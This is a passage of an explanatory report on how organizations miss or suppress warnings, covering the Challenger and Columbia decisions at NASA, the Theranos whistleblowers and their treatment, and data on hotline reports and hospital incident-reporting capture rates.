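Aldrich spoke to Mulloy and Reinartz by phone at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, but not the O-rings. Earlier that evening, Reinartz's deputy had recommended alerting Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to.

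Mulloy argued that managers at his level solved many problems without telling Aldrich. No launch rule prohibited flying at that temperature, and Thiokol had agreed to fly, so he saw nothing left to report. General Donald Kutyna, a commissioner, answered that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

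The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Thomas told the commission the same. This may well be right, but people say such things more easily after a disaster, and Lucas's reaction gives some reason for doubt. He knew that some people at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53°F, but he did nothing because Reinartz told him that everyone now agreed and he saw a document signed by a Thiokol vice president. Aldrich might have reacted the same way to the same summary. It would have been more useful to tell them that the engineers still disagreed, which a fax giving the company's final position left out.

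### Damage and temperature

The teleconference participants came close to settling whether cold caused the damage, but they were comparing the wrong flights. Someone pointed out that an October 1985 flight had also had blow-by, with its rings at 75°F. If the seals leaked in both warm and cold weather, temperature might not matter. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse. According to Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their paper with Boisjoly, the grease on the cold flight was jet black along as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference, while the grease on the warm flight was light gray along 30 to 40 degrees.

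Seven earlier flights had damage in a field joint, with the joints at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. All the flights without damage were at 66°F or above. The link between cold and damage is visible only when those flights are included, because the temperatures of the damaged flights alone look fairly evenly spread.

| What counts as damage | Flights at 63°F or below | Flights at 66°F or above |
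|---|---|---|
| Damage to a field joint | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, after NASA changed the leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Damage to a field or nozzle joint | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 |

The first row shows the comparison that the Rogers Commission made. The boosters from one of the twenty warm flights sank before anyone could examine them, which leaves 23 flights in total, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is about 1 in 250.

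The second row addresses another possible cause of the damage, the leak test crews ran before each launch by applying compressed air to the seals. From February 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did eleven warm flights, only two of which had damaged field joints. The leak test therefore can't account for the whole difference between cold and warm flights.

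The case for temperature looks weaker in the third row, which includes nozzle joints. These were often damaged in warm weather, and counting them brings the number of flights with some damage to 14 of 23. All four cold flights would fall among those 14 by chance about 1 time in 9, which would not convince many people. An engineer who treated all seal damage as one problem could reasonably have missed the effect of cold on the field joints, one of which later failed on Challenger.

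In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure. They estimated it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, and at 2% or a little above if NASA had waited for 60°F. The University of Waterloo uses the opening of their paper to teach statistics students about judging a trend from only part of the data.

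The estimate is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. When the statisticians tried to allow for this, their median estimate was still at least 13%, but the average of the possible values was at least 16% because they could not rule out a much higher risk.

### Who had to prove what

If the risk was 13%, Challenger would probably have survived the launch, so it mattered who had the burden of proof. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles had switched that evening without his noticing: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues could not prove it, so he changed his vote.

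Suppose NASA would accept a 1% risk of losing the shuttle to a failed seal. Under the usual rule, the engineers would only have had to show that nobody could be confident the risk was below 1%. They could have done so easily, because no shuttle had flown in such cold and the last very cold flight had the worst blow-by in a field joint. Under the reversed rule, they would have had to show that the seals would probably fail, which they could not have done even with the 1989 estimate.

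Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's seals had held, so if the engineers had proved that all of them would fail, the proof would have been wrong.

Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol's Brian Russell thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues find it hard to reconcile this with what happened. The engineers believed they had shown the risk was higher, but the managers did not treat that as a reason to wait.

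NASA's managers had some evidence on their side. The seals had held in four ground firings at 47°F to 50°F, and single O-rings had worked at 30°F in a laboratory rig, though not in a real joint. The managers could also fairly ask why 53°F mattered when Thiokol had just reported blow-by at 75°F. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed. They had lost that argument in August, so they argued instead for a limit at 53°F, the coldest temperature in the flight record. The limit was clear but easy to attack, and it didn't reflect the real reason for their alarm.

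McDonald thought 40°F was a better limit than 53°F because he understood the motors to be qualified only down to 40°F. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even if the air dropped to 100 below zero for several hours.

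Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by repeating its advice, since Hardy had said he would not overrule the company. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way at Marshall's urging in order to "accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him and said the managers had been swayed by tests in which rings still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them. But those tests measured how much damage a ring could survive, and the engineers were worried that a cold ring would not reach the gap in time.

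### Three explanations

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process for the Challenger launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center tended to try to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to their superiors. In the clearest example, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, put a formal launch constraint on the shuttle in July 1985 because of a damaged nozzle seal, then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to Level II, the shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center. But neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, nor Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters, heard of this one.

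Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. Mulloy called the entry an error. Thiokol had requested the closure in December, and when the commissioners asked Russell why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more weight to the normalization of deviance, meaning that people had come to regard problems as normal. The history of the O-rings fits this explanation well. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, inspectors found a ring with 0.053 inches burned away. By 1984 Thiokol was predicting that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches and arguing that this was safe, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory. In 1985 the ring in the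 nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy and his colleagues blamed a faulty leak test, tightened the test, and carried on.

Each step had an engineering argument behind it, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that argument, as near misses often do. Even Boisjoly said on the teleconference that he had been comfortable flying within the range of temperatures NASA had already experienced. If Vaughan is right, Mulloy had stopped seeing the O-rings as a problem to report, and so was not hiding a danger from Aldrich.

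Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, is that the way an organization divides its work can hide information without anyone intending it. Aldrich's testimony contains several examples. NASA headquarters and Marshall had reviewed the seals in the summer of 1985 without involving his office. Marshall had ordered new booster casings to test better joints, but the budget went straight to headquarters. The booster project did not classify erosion as an "anomaly", so it never entered the reports Aldrich received after each flight. At GM, classification hid the ignition switch problem in much the same way, because engineers filed it as a convenience problem.

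These two explanations are largely compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If managers withheld bad news, a rule requiring them to report it would help. If they thought the problem was under control, they would have nothing to report under that rule, so someone who had not grown used to the damage would also need to look at it.

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation, arguing that they had the right theory but obscured it with 13 poorly designed charts. The charts gave temperatures for only two flights and left out the flights without damage. If the engineers had drawn one graph of damage against temperature for every flight, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

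Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph because they knew the O-ring temperatures for only two of the earlier flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 but never received them. The graph also combines different kinds of damage into a single score, when the engineers were worried about blow-by. It mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ a lot. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, while the rings were still at about 53°F.

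Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is convincing on its main point, that it is unfair to blame the engineers for leaving out numbers they had asked for and not received. Tufte is still right that the undamaged flights were the most informative evidence, and the commissioners assembled the temperatures within a few months. The paper also concedes that working out the ring temperature for every flight would have seemed a waste of time before anyone thought temperature mattered.

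Nobody can test whether the graph would have changed the decision. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* reasonably argues that bad decisions, rather than bad slides, kill people. A graph would have helped the engineers show that the risk was higher, which some managers already partly accepted, but it could not have shown that the seals would fail at 31°F.

### The pictures of Columbia's wing

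Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About a minute later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, but nobody noticed at the time (NASA, 2013). Engineers saw the impact the next morning when they reviewed the launch film, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The film did not show what the foam had done to the wing. Military cameras might have been able to show it, and people at NASA and its main shuttle contractor asked for pictures through three routes.

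| Date | Who asked | Who received the request |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, head of Johnson's shuttle engineering office |

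Hale got furthest when he phoned a Defense Department representative on January 22, and the representative began looking for a way to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, had the effort stopped the same day. She had heard somebody wanted images but could not find anyone with a formal requirement for them, and nobody checked with Rocha's team. Ham later told reporters she had never learned of the engineers' requests, according to The New York Times (2003).

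Rocha also weakened his request by sending it through Johnson's engineering department instead of to the managers running the mission. The managers took it as engineers wanting more data, not as an urgent need. After the request was turned down, he wrote a much blunter email but didn't send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

He had already emailed Johnson four days into the flight to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, but got no reply. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, *Decision-making during the flight* lists this as the first of eight missed opportunities. Near the end of the mission, a senior official at headquarters passed up an outside offer of help. Furniss reported that it came from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency and that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed NASA's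 bureaucracy for the failure to accept it.

The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, and this time the demand was circular. Rocha's team needed pictures to find out whether the wing was badly damaged, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. The team was requesting much less than Thiokol's engineers had, since taking pictures did not require anyone to cancel or delay anything.

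Gehman said before the final report that he did not know whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The crew could not easily have repaired the wing. NASA later concluded in an analysis for the investigators that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had recognized the damage early in the flight. The rescue would have been risky and hurried, and without pictures nobody had reason to consider it.

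Foam loss had become as familiar as O-ring damage. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam came off the same part of the tank as it later would on Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers for the first time recorded such a loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly". At the next flight's readiness review, they accepted with little question that it was safe to fly. The "action" label was the same kind that had kept O-ring erosion out of Aldrich's reports.

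NASA's leaders had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the people doing the work said there was. The board found that most of the evidence supported the workers. Serious foam damage would have delayed every later flight, so managers had a reason to hope there was none, though this doesn't show that the deadline decided what happened to the pictures.

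### What had changed since Challenger

After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore expected to find a vigorous safety organization, quite unlike the one of 1986, but found that safety staff had said little during Columbia's flight. On January 22 a safety manager from headquarters discussed the pictures with a colleague at Johnson and then with the agency's head of safety, but neither conversation led to action.

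The reform had given engineers more people to report concerns to, but those people could not easily act on what they heard. The shuttle program paid for much of the safety work on its own flights, and safety staff relied heavily on its analyses. If program managers said foam was a familiar problem, safety staff had little independent basis for disagreeing. Each of the three requests for pictures also needed approval from the managers running the mission.

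The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had lost both shuttles partly through a failure of its organizational system, and that replacing individual managers would not be enough. According to NASA, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so its agreement with her account of Challenger is not independent confirmation. The facts about how managers classified the foam and handled the requests came from other parts of the investigation and support her view fairly well.

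The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence that other fixes would last without changes to the organization, and it predicted that people inside NASA would resist those changes. NASA later adopted formal rules for technical dissent. Under such rules, Boisjoly could have had his disagreement recorded and sent to someone above Mulloy, and Rocha would have had a recognized way to appeal to someone above his managers.

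## What Theranos employees could do when the leaders were the problem

A right to appeal over his managers' heads could have helped Roger Boisjoly only if someone higher up was willing to stop the launch. At Theranos, a blood-testing company in California, employees' complaints reached the company's leaders and changed nothing. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Her romantic partner, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, was its president and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' blood. According to Good Morning America, Holmes conceded in a deposition that he had no qualifications in laboratory testing.

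Separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors in 2022. Balwani's jury also convicted him of defrauding patients, but Holmes's jury acquitted her of those charges. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). The fullest summary of the evidence is the United States Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Prosecutors wrote it to defend the verdict against Holmes, but they cite testimony and exhibits throughout, and Nguyen's account of the laboratory is much the same.

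### Tests that failed their own checks

Theranos began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. It told investors that its own device could run any common blood test on a drop from a fingertip. The device it used for patients, the Edison, never ran more than 12 kinds of test, and Theranos secretly ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. At the launch, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device. Several scientists resigned over this. Holmes responded to their concerns by saying that she had made a promise to Walgreens and didn't have much choice.

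Erika Cheung started in the laboratory that October, straight out of college. Before testing patients' blood, she checked the Edison's accuracy by running quality controls, samples with a known concentration of a substance such as vitamin D. She estimated that about one control in four failed. Federal inspectors later put the failure rate for the company's own devices at 29%, according to Fortune (2016). Cheung testified that the Edison sometimes showed three times as much vitamin D as a conventional machine did when both tested the same patient's blood, according to KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*.

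When a control fails, a laboratory should look for the cause. Theranos staff often deleted the readings that didn't fit, up to two out of six, according to Cheung's testimony in BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. Suppose the true value is 100, the laboratory accepts an average within 10% of it, and the device reads 96, 99, 101, 104, 140 and 150. The average is 115, so the device fails. Deleting the two highest readings lowers the average to 100, and the device passes even though a third of its readings were at least 40% too high.

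The conventional machines had problems too. Westgard QC's *Another thing about Theranos* quotes the inspectors' notes on a clotting test that Theranos ran on a Siemens analyzer. The laboratory accepted control results within two standard deviations of the mean. With one control a day, a sound test should fall below that range on one or two days out of 69, but the inspectors counted 32. On one September day staff ran the control 12 times without getting an acceptable value, and on 23 of the 32 bad days they didn't rerun it at all.

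Laboratories also have to pass proficiency tests, in which they analyze samples of known content as a neutral check on their accuracy. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that the company ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines while it ran some patients' samples on its own machine, the Edison. A good score was therefore not evidence that the Edison was accurate. When Theranos ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw large differences in the results.

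Theranos pointed out after the inspection that the inspectors had not found "cheating" on proficiency tests or an employee deleting control data, so these two allegations depend on the witnesses' accounts. But the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees blood laboratories, cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014 (CMS (2016)). Cheung, who had left a month before that date, testified that there were "no rules" about which readings to delete.

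### Whom they told

Cheung, her colleague Tyler Shultz and the laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, first complained inside the company. Shultz, then 22, was a grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Rosendorff repeatedly warns Holmes and Balwani | He resigns in November 2014 |
| Early 2014 | Shultz complains to Holmes about discarded data | A vice president explains the data away |
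| April 11, 2014 | Shultz emails Holmes | Balwani sends a withering reply |
| By April 2014 | Cheung takes her concerns to Balwani | He dismisses them, and she leaves that month |
| 2014 | Shultz and Cheung tell George Shultz | He believes Holmes |
| 2014 | Shultz complains to New York State under an alias | Theranos goes on testing patients |
| From spring 2015 | Former employees talk to The Wall Street Journal | Legal threats, then an article on October 15 |
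| 2015 | Cheung alerts the federal regulator | An inspection that ends in sanctions |

The vice president told Shultz that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results, according to KQED. Shultz did not accept this. His email accused Theranos of doctoring research and ignoring failed quality checks, and Holmes forwarded it to Balwani, as KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016) relates. Cheung came away from her own meeting with Balwani believing that if she wanted to keep her job she had to "process patient samples without question". The sheets on which she recorded failed controls kept disappearing, according to the Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower’s path to coming forward?*

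Rosendorff had the most formal authority of the three, because he was responsible for making sure the laboratory's results were fit for patient care. Like the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA, he had duties under federal rules but was paid by the company. He concluded that management cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. He asked Balwani whether the company could take his name off the laboratory's license, and he considered filing a whistleblower lawsuit, according to Dark Daily. Holmes's lawyers cross-examined him for more than four days and argued that his incompetence had hidden the laboratory's problems from her.

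In May 2015, while a Journal reporter was making inquiries, Balwani texted Holmes that he thought the sources were Tyler, Erika and Adam. "I know," she replied. In June, the prominent lawyer David Boies sent Cheung a letter telling her to stop disclosing trade secrets and making "false and defamatory" statements. Theranos accused Shultz of breaking his confidentiality agreement, sent lawyers to press him for the names of others, and hired private investigators to follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. He recalled in WVTF's *Theranos whistleblower welcomes the guilty verdict against Elizabeth Holmes* (2022) that his parents had advised him to quit quietly. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

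### When the complaint lands on the wrong desk

Theranos did well on most of the five steps a warning must go through. A new graduate recognized the problem, and the trial judge thought any layperson could have done so. He reasoned that if every toaster of one model keeps burning the bread, the user can conclude that something is wrong with the toaster. Employees reported what they saw, with data, and their reports reached the chief executive quickly and without being softened.

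The decision step failed because Holmes and Balwani already knew about the problems. In private texts they called the laboratory a "disaster zone". Employees who brought them more evidence would only have repeated what they knew, and a hotline or ombuds office that reported to them would have been equally useless.

Complaining to someone outside the company who can act without the leaders' consent raises the chance that somebody intervenes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that leaders like those at Theranos can be persuaded at all. Ten internal complaints leave the chance near 5%, because leaders who can't be persuaded will reject all ten. Adding one complaint to a regulator that acts on 30% of the complaints it receives raises the chance of intervention to about a third.

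An internal complaint can also hurt the person who makes it. Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff had each argued with Holmes or Balwani about the tests, which must have made it fairly easy to guess who was talking to the reporter. Employees who suspect their leaders of fraud therefore have a reason to go outside the company first. But someone at Cheung's level usually can't tell in advance whether a manager is ignorant, mistaken or dishonest, and would ordinarily find out by telling the manager about the problem.

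### What a more independent board would have needed

Tyler Shultz urged his grandfather to lead the board in holding Holmes to account, according to Michigan Public (2022). George Shultz answered that Holmes had assured him the company went "above and beyond all regulatory standards".

George Shultz had more evidence than his grandson's opinion. Over dinner at his house, Cheung told him that the company's demonstrations were a facade. She said a visitor would see a cartridge of his blood go into an Edison. After the visitor left, employees would take it out and carry it to modified commercial machines downstairs. A director could have checked this in an afternoon by asking to follow the cartridge. He could also have had a few volunteers give two samples each and sent one set to another laboratory. Shultz instead asked Holmes, whose word could not settle the matter.

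The board was still relying on Holmes after the Journal's article appeared. On November 1, 2015, she emailed directors a message for shareholders. One director praised her team's work and asked whether directors could pass on the attachments "to help calm the waters", according to an exhibit from the Northern District of California, the court that tried her. The recipients included Boies, who had sent Cheung the warning letter.

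Outside directors are not usefully independent if all their information comes from the chief executive. They also need their own technical advice and the right to question the laboratory director alone. A board that interviewed departing laboratory directors would have heard in November 2014 why Rosendorff was leaving. It might also have asked about his replacement, Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for Theranos in a year.

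### An inspector who knows where to look

New York's officials were an odd choice of regulator because the Edisons were in a laboratory in California. But they ran a proficiency-testing program in which Theranos took part, according to Longreads' *Theranos whistleblower shook the company and his family* (2016), and Shultz's complaint was about the kind of testing they supervised. He made it about a year and a half before federal inspectors arrived.

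Inspection powers alone had not been enough either. When regulators visited in 2013, Holmes had them taken along a route that passed only other manufacturers' machines, according to the United States Attorney's Office. Inspectors can ask to see any room, but they have to know which one to ask about, and usually only an insider can tell them.

Dark Daily reports that Cheung eventually alerted federal regulators to the failures. CMS called its 2015 visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so at least one complaint helped prompt it, though we can't tell from the title who complained. The inspectors came unannounced and finished on site on November 20. In January 2016, CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report finding that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes conceded at trial that the report vindicated what Cheung and Shultz had told her about quality control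 in early 2014.

CMS could also reject an inadequate answer from Theranos, which no employee could do. In February, the company replied that it expected "no patient impact" from several of the failures. CMS objected that Theranos had not explained how it reached this conclusion, and noted that some documents the company cited were missing. In March, CMS rejected the reply and proposed sanctions.

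Kingshuk Das, the new laboratory director, was reviewing the old data. He told Holmes that the Edisons apparently had not worked "from the very beginning" and were detecting a prostate marker in women's blood, though only men should have it. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice, but Theranos voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 in total. Rosendorff had given Holmes a similar message when he was laboratory director, and the main difference was that a regulator was waiting for a reply from Das.

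The remedy came almost two years after Shultz's email, when inspectors forced Theranos to review results that doctors and patients had already relied on. The company had stopped using the Edison by July 2015, before the inspectors arrived. The mistaken results it had sent out, from one machine or another, included a positive HIV test and a warning of miscarriage to a woman with a healthy pregnancy. In July 2016 CMS banned Holmes from the laboratory business for two years, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. The laboratory closed later that year.

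The Journal had no power to inspect Theranos, but its article reached people who could act on it. Within weeks, Walgreens, which had been paying for a service it misunderstood, was preparing to leave and complained that it had learned the facts from the media. Several witnesses told the jury that the article changed their view of what the device could do.

### Secrets a company may keep

Theranos relied heavily on confidentiality. In a 2014 email thread that the Northern District of California has published, a manager wrote that the team that validated the tests "also needs to sign our trade secret document". A company with a new device has good reasons for such agreements. But the people who validate a test are the first to learn if it doesn't work, and an agreement that covers everything they know would also cover evidence that the test fails.

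A narrower confidentiality agreement can protect the chemistry and still allow an employee to report a danger. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, which became law in May 2016, after these events, shields people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Cheung's complaint to CMS would probably have qualified, but her conversations with a reporter would not. The law also doesn't clearly cover an engineer who thinks a product is dangerous but knows of no law that anyone has broken. Employees of AI companies face a similar gap, which newer laws only partly close.

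Legal immunity also does little to reduce the cost of a dispute. Shultz's family spent $400,000 even though the dispute never went to trial. A threatening letter may be enough to silence someone with less money, even if its legal claim is weak.

### Inside first, and what happens next

The three Theranos employees behaved like most whistleblowers we have figures on. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips about financial wrongdoing, has reported for several years that roughly four in five of the insiders who won an award had first raised the matter within their company or knew that a supervisor was aware of it. The share among all whistleblowers may be lower, because those figures leave out people whose tips led nowhere and the SEC's rules favor employees who use internal channels. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that employees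 rush to regulators for money.

Estimates of retaliation vary far more. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, about a fifth of American employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2013, compared with 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have increased fourfold in seven years, so much of the rise probably reflects how the surveys asked about it and who answered. The surveys also measure what employees perceived, and count everything from being snubbed to being fired. They support the claim that retaliation is common, but no single rate is very reliable.

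Both sets of figures concern misconduct. An engineer who reports a doubtful weld isn't accusing anyone of a crime, so the report may meet less hostility, or it may get less attention.

### Fraud and honest error

Holmes and Balwani were deceiving people, so better evidence mainly gave them more to hide. GM's engineers in 2005 and Mulloy at NASA, by contrast, were honestly wrong. The engineers thought a stalling car was an inconvenience, and Mulloy argued openly for a launch he believed was safe. Better evidence can change the minds of people who are honestly wrong, so in such cases it is worth improving how a company hears and reviews warnings.

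Outside reporting is also less certain to resolve honest disagreements. CMS had written standards for laboratories, and the control samples had known values, so an inspector could establish that Theranos was failing without relying on either side's account. Engineers had no comparable reference for how an O-ring would perform at 31°F. If Boisjoly had called a regulator the night before the Challenger launch, the official would have heard two groups of qualified engineers disagree about limited data and would have had no rule for deciding between them.

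GM in 2012 falls somewhere between the two. Nobody there had set out to build a fraudulent product, but if an employee had complained to the people keeping the switch out of the recall process, those people would already have known about the problem.

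## What share of problems formal reports capture

The cases of GM, Boeing, NASA and Theranos show how organizations lose warnings but not how often. To work that out, researchers need to know how many problems employees reported and how many there were to report. Hotline companies can count the reports because they record every one. The best evidence on the total number of problems comes from hospitals, where reviewers can search patients' records for harm that staff never reported.

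### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. According to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, the data covered about 15 years and came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other organizations.

Firms whose hotlines got more use had less legal trouble afterward. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between an average firm and one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

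Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that more reports usually mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the firm has more of them. Many executives apparently disagree. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article by the research team, says many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports, which a firm can reach by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

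The finding may not mean that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Firms with weak governance, weak internal controls or rapid growth used their hotlines less, according to a passage from the study in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Such firms might well be sued more often regardless of what they did about hotlines. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but nobody has a good measure of managers' decency and competence, which could lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The lawsuits came a year after the reports, so they can't have caused the reports, but the two could still share a common cause.

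### What people use hotlines for

Stubben and Welch's examples are theft, harassment and financial manipulation. An employee who complains about harassment and gets a fair hearing has less reason to sue, so a hotline could plausibly reduce lawsuits of that kind. Whether it would also catch a faulty brake controller depends partly on whether employees use it to report technical faults.

Very few people do. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025:

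| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Workplace conduct, such as harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters | 47.8% |
| Business integrity, apart from product quality and safety | 33.8% |
| Environment, health and safety | 7.2% |
| Misuse of company assets | 3.8% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% |
| Other | 4.4% |

The organizations received about 69 reports on workplace conduct for each one on product quality and safety. They employ about 77 million people in total and received about two product reports a year per 10,000 employees. The health and safety category is larger, but it mainly covers workplace hazards, such as unsafe equipment and threats of violence.

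The share of product reports is probably higher at engineering companies. Retailers, health care providers and financial firms top NAVEX's list of industries, and few of their employees do design work. NAVEX also calculates a median across organizations, so that the largest don't dominate, and by that measure product reports made up 1.85%. Some technical warnings may also be filed under "other business integrity", a catch-all category with nearly a quarter of all reports. Even so, the link between hotlines and lawsuits is based mostly on personnel complaints, so it is weak evidence about technical warnings.

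Hotlines receive few product reports, but when investigators reached a finding, they upheld 69% of them at least in part, compared with 32% of discrimination reports and 16% of retaliation reports. Only 18% of product reports were anonymous, compared with 43% of incivility reports. This may mean that people feel fairly safe reporting a product fault, or that engineers who want anonymity don't report at all because so few people know about a given fault that the details would identify them. The high rate of upheld reports could also mean that people wait until they have solid proof, in which case the hotline misses the early, uncertain warnings that would be most useful.

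None of these figures shows how many product faults went unreported. NAVEX can count only what people send in.

### How to calculate a capture rate

A capture rate is the share of real problems that a reporting channel picks up. To calculate it, reviewers search for problems without using the reports, then check how many of them are also in the reporting system. If reviewers find 50 problems and employees had reported 10 of them, the capture rate is 20%.

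The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) studied this question in hospitals. Reviewers randomly sampled 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, who had left the hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records for signs of harm from medical care, and physicians then examined 420 cases closely. They found 302 instances of harm, which the inspector general calls events, ranging from problems that needed brief treatment to deaths.

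HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals had reports of 40 of the 293 harmful events they answered for, or about 14%. OIG staff had described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether anyone had reported it. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because OIG asked two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports.

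The hospital administrators' explanations for the missing reports correspond to the first two of the five steps a warning has to pass. They thought that staff probably hadn't recognized 62% of all events as something they ought to report, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and may have preferred to blame misunderstanding rather than fear. But if they were even roughly right, a promise of protection from retaliation would have addressed only the smaller group.

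Staff were no better at reporting serious harm, and had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Four patients on blood thinners bled to death, and no one filed a report. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the inspector general that they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of the hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

### Two more hospital studies

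Staff reports did even worse in an earlier sample. *'Global Trigger Tool'* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting, automated indicators based on the codes hospitals record at discharge, and the trigger tool. With the trigger tool, trained reviewers search each patient's chart for clues such as an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a physician checks the result.

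The trigger tool found 354 of the 393 events, the automated indicators found 35, and voluntary reports found four, or 1%. Classen and colleagues chose hospitals that had well-known safety programs and had invested in reporting, so neglect probably doesn't explain the low share of voluntary reports. The true total was probably higher than 393, because all three methods miss harm that nobody wrote down.

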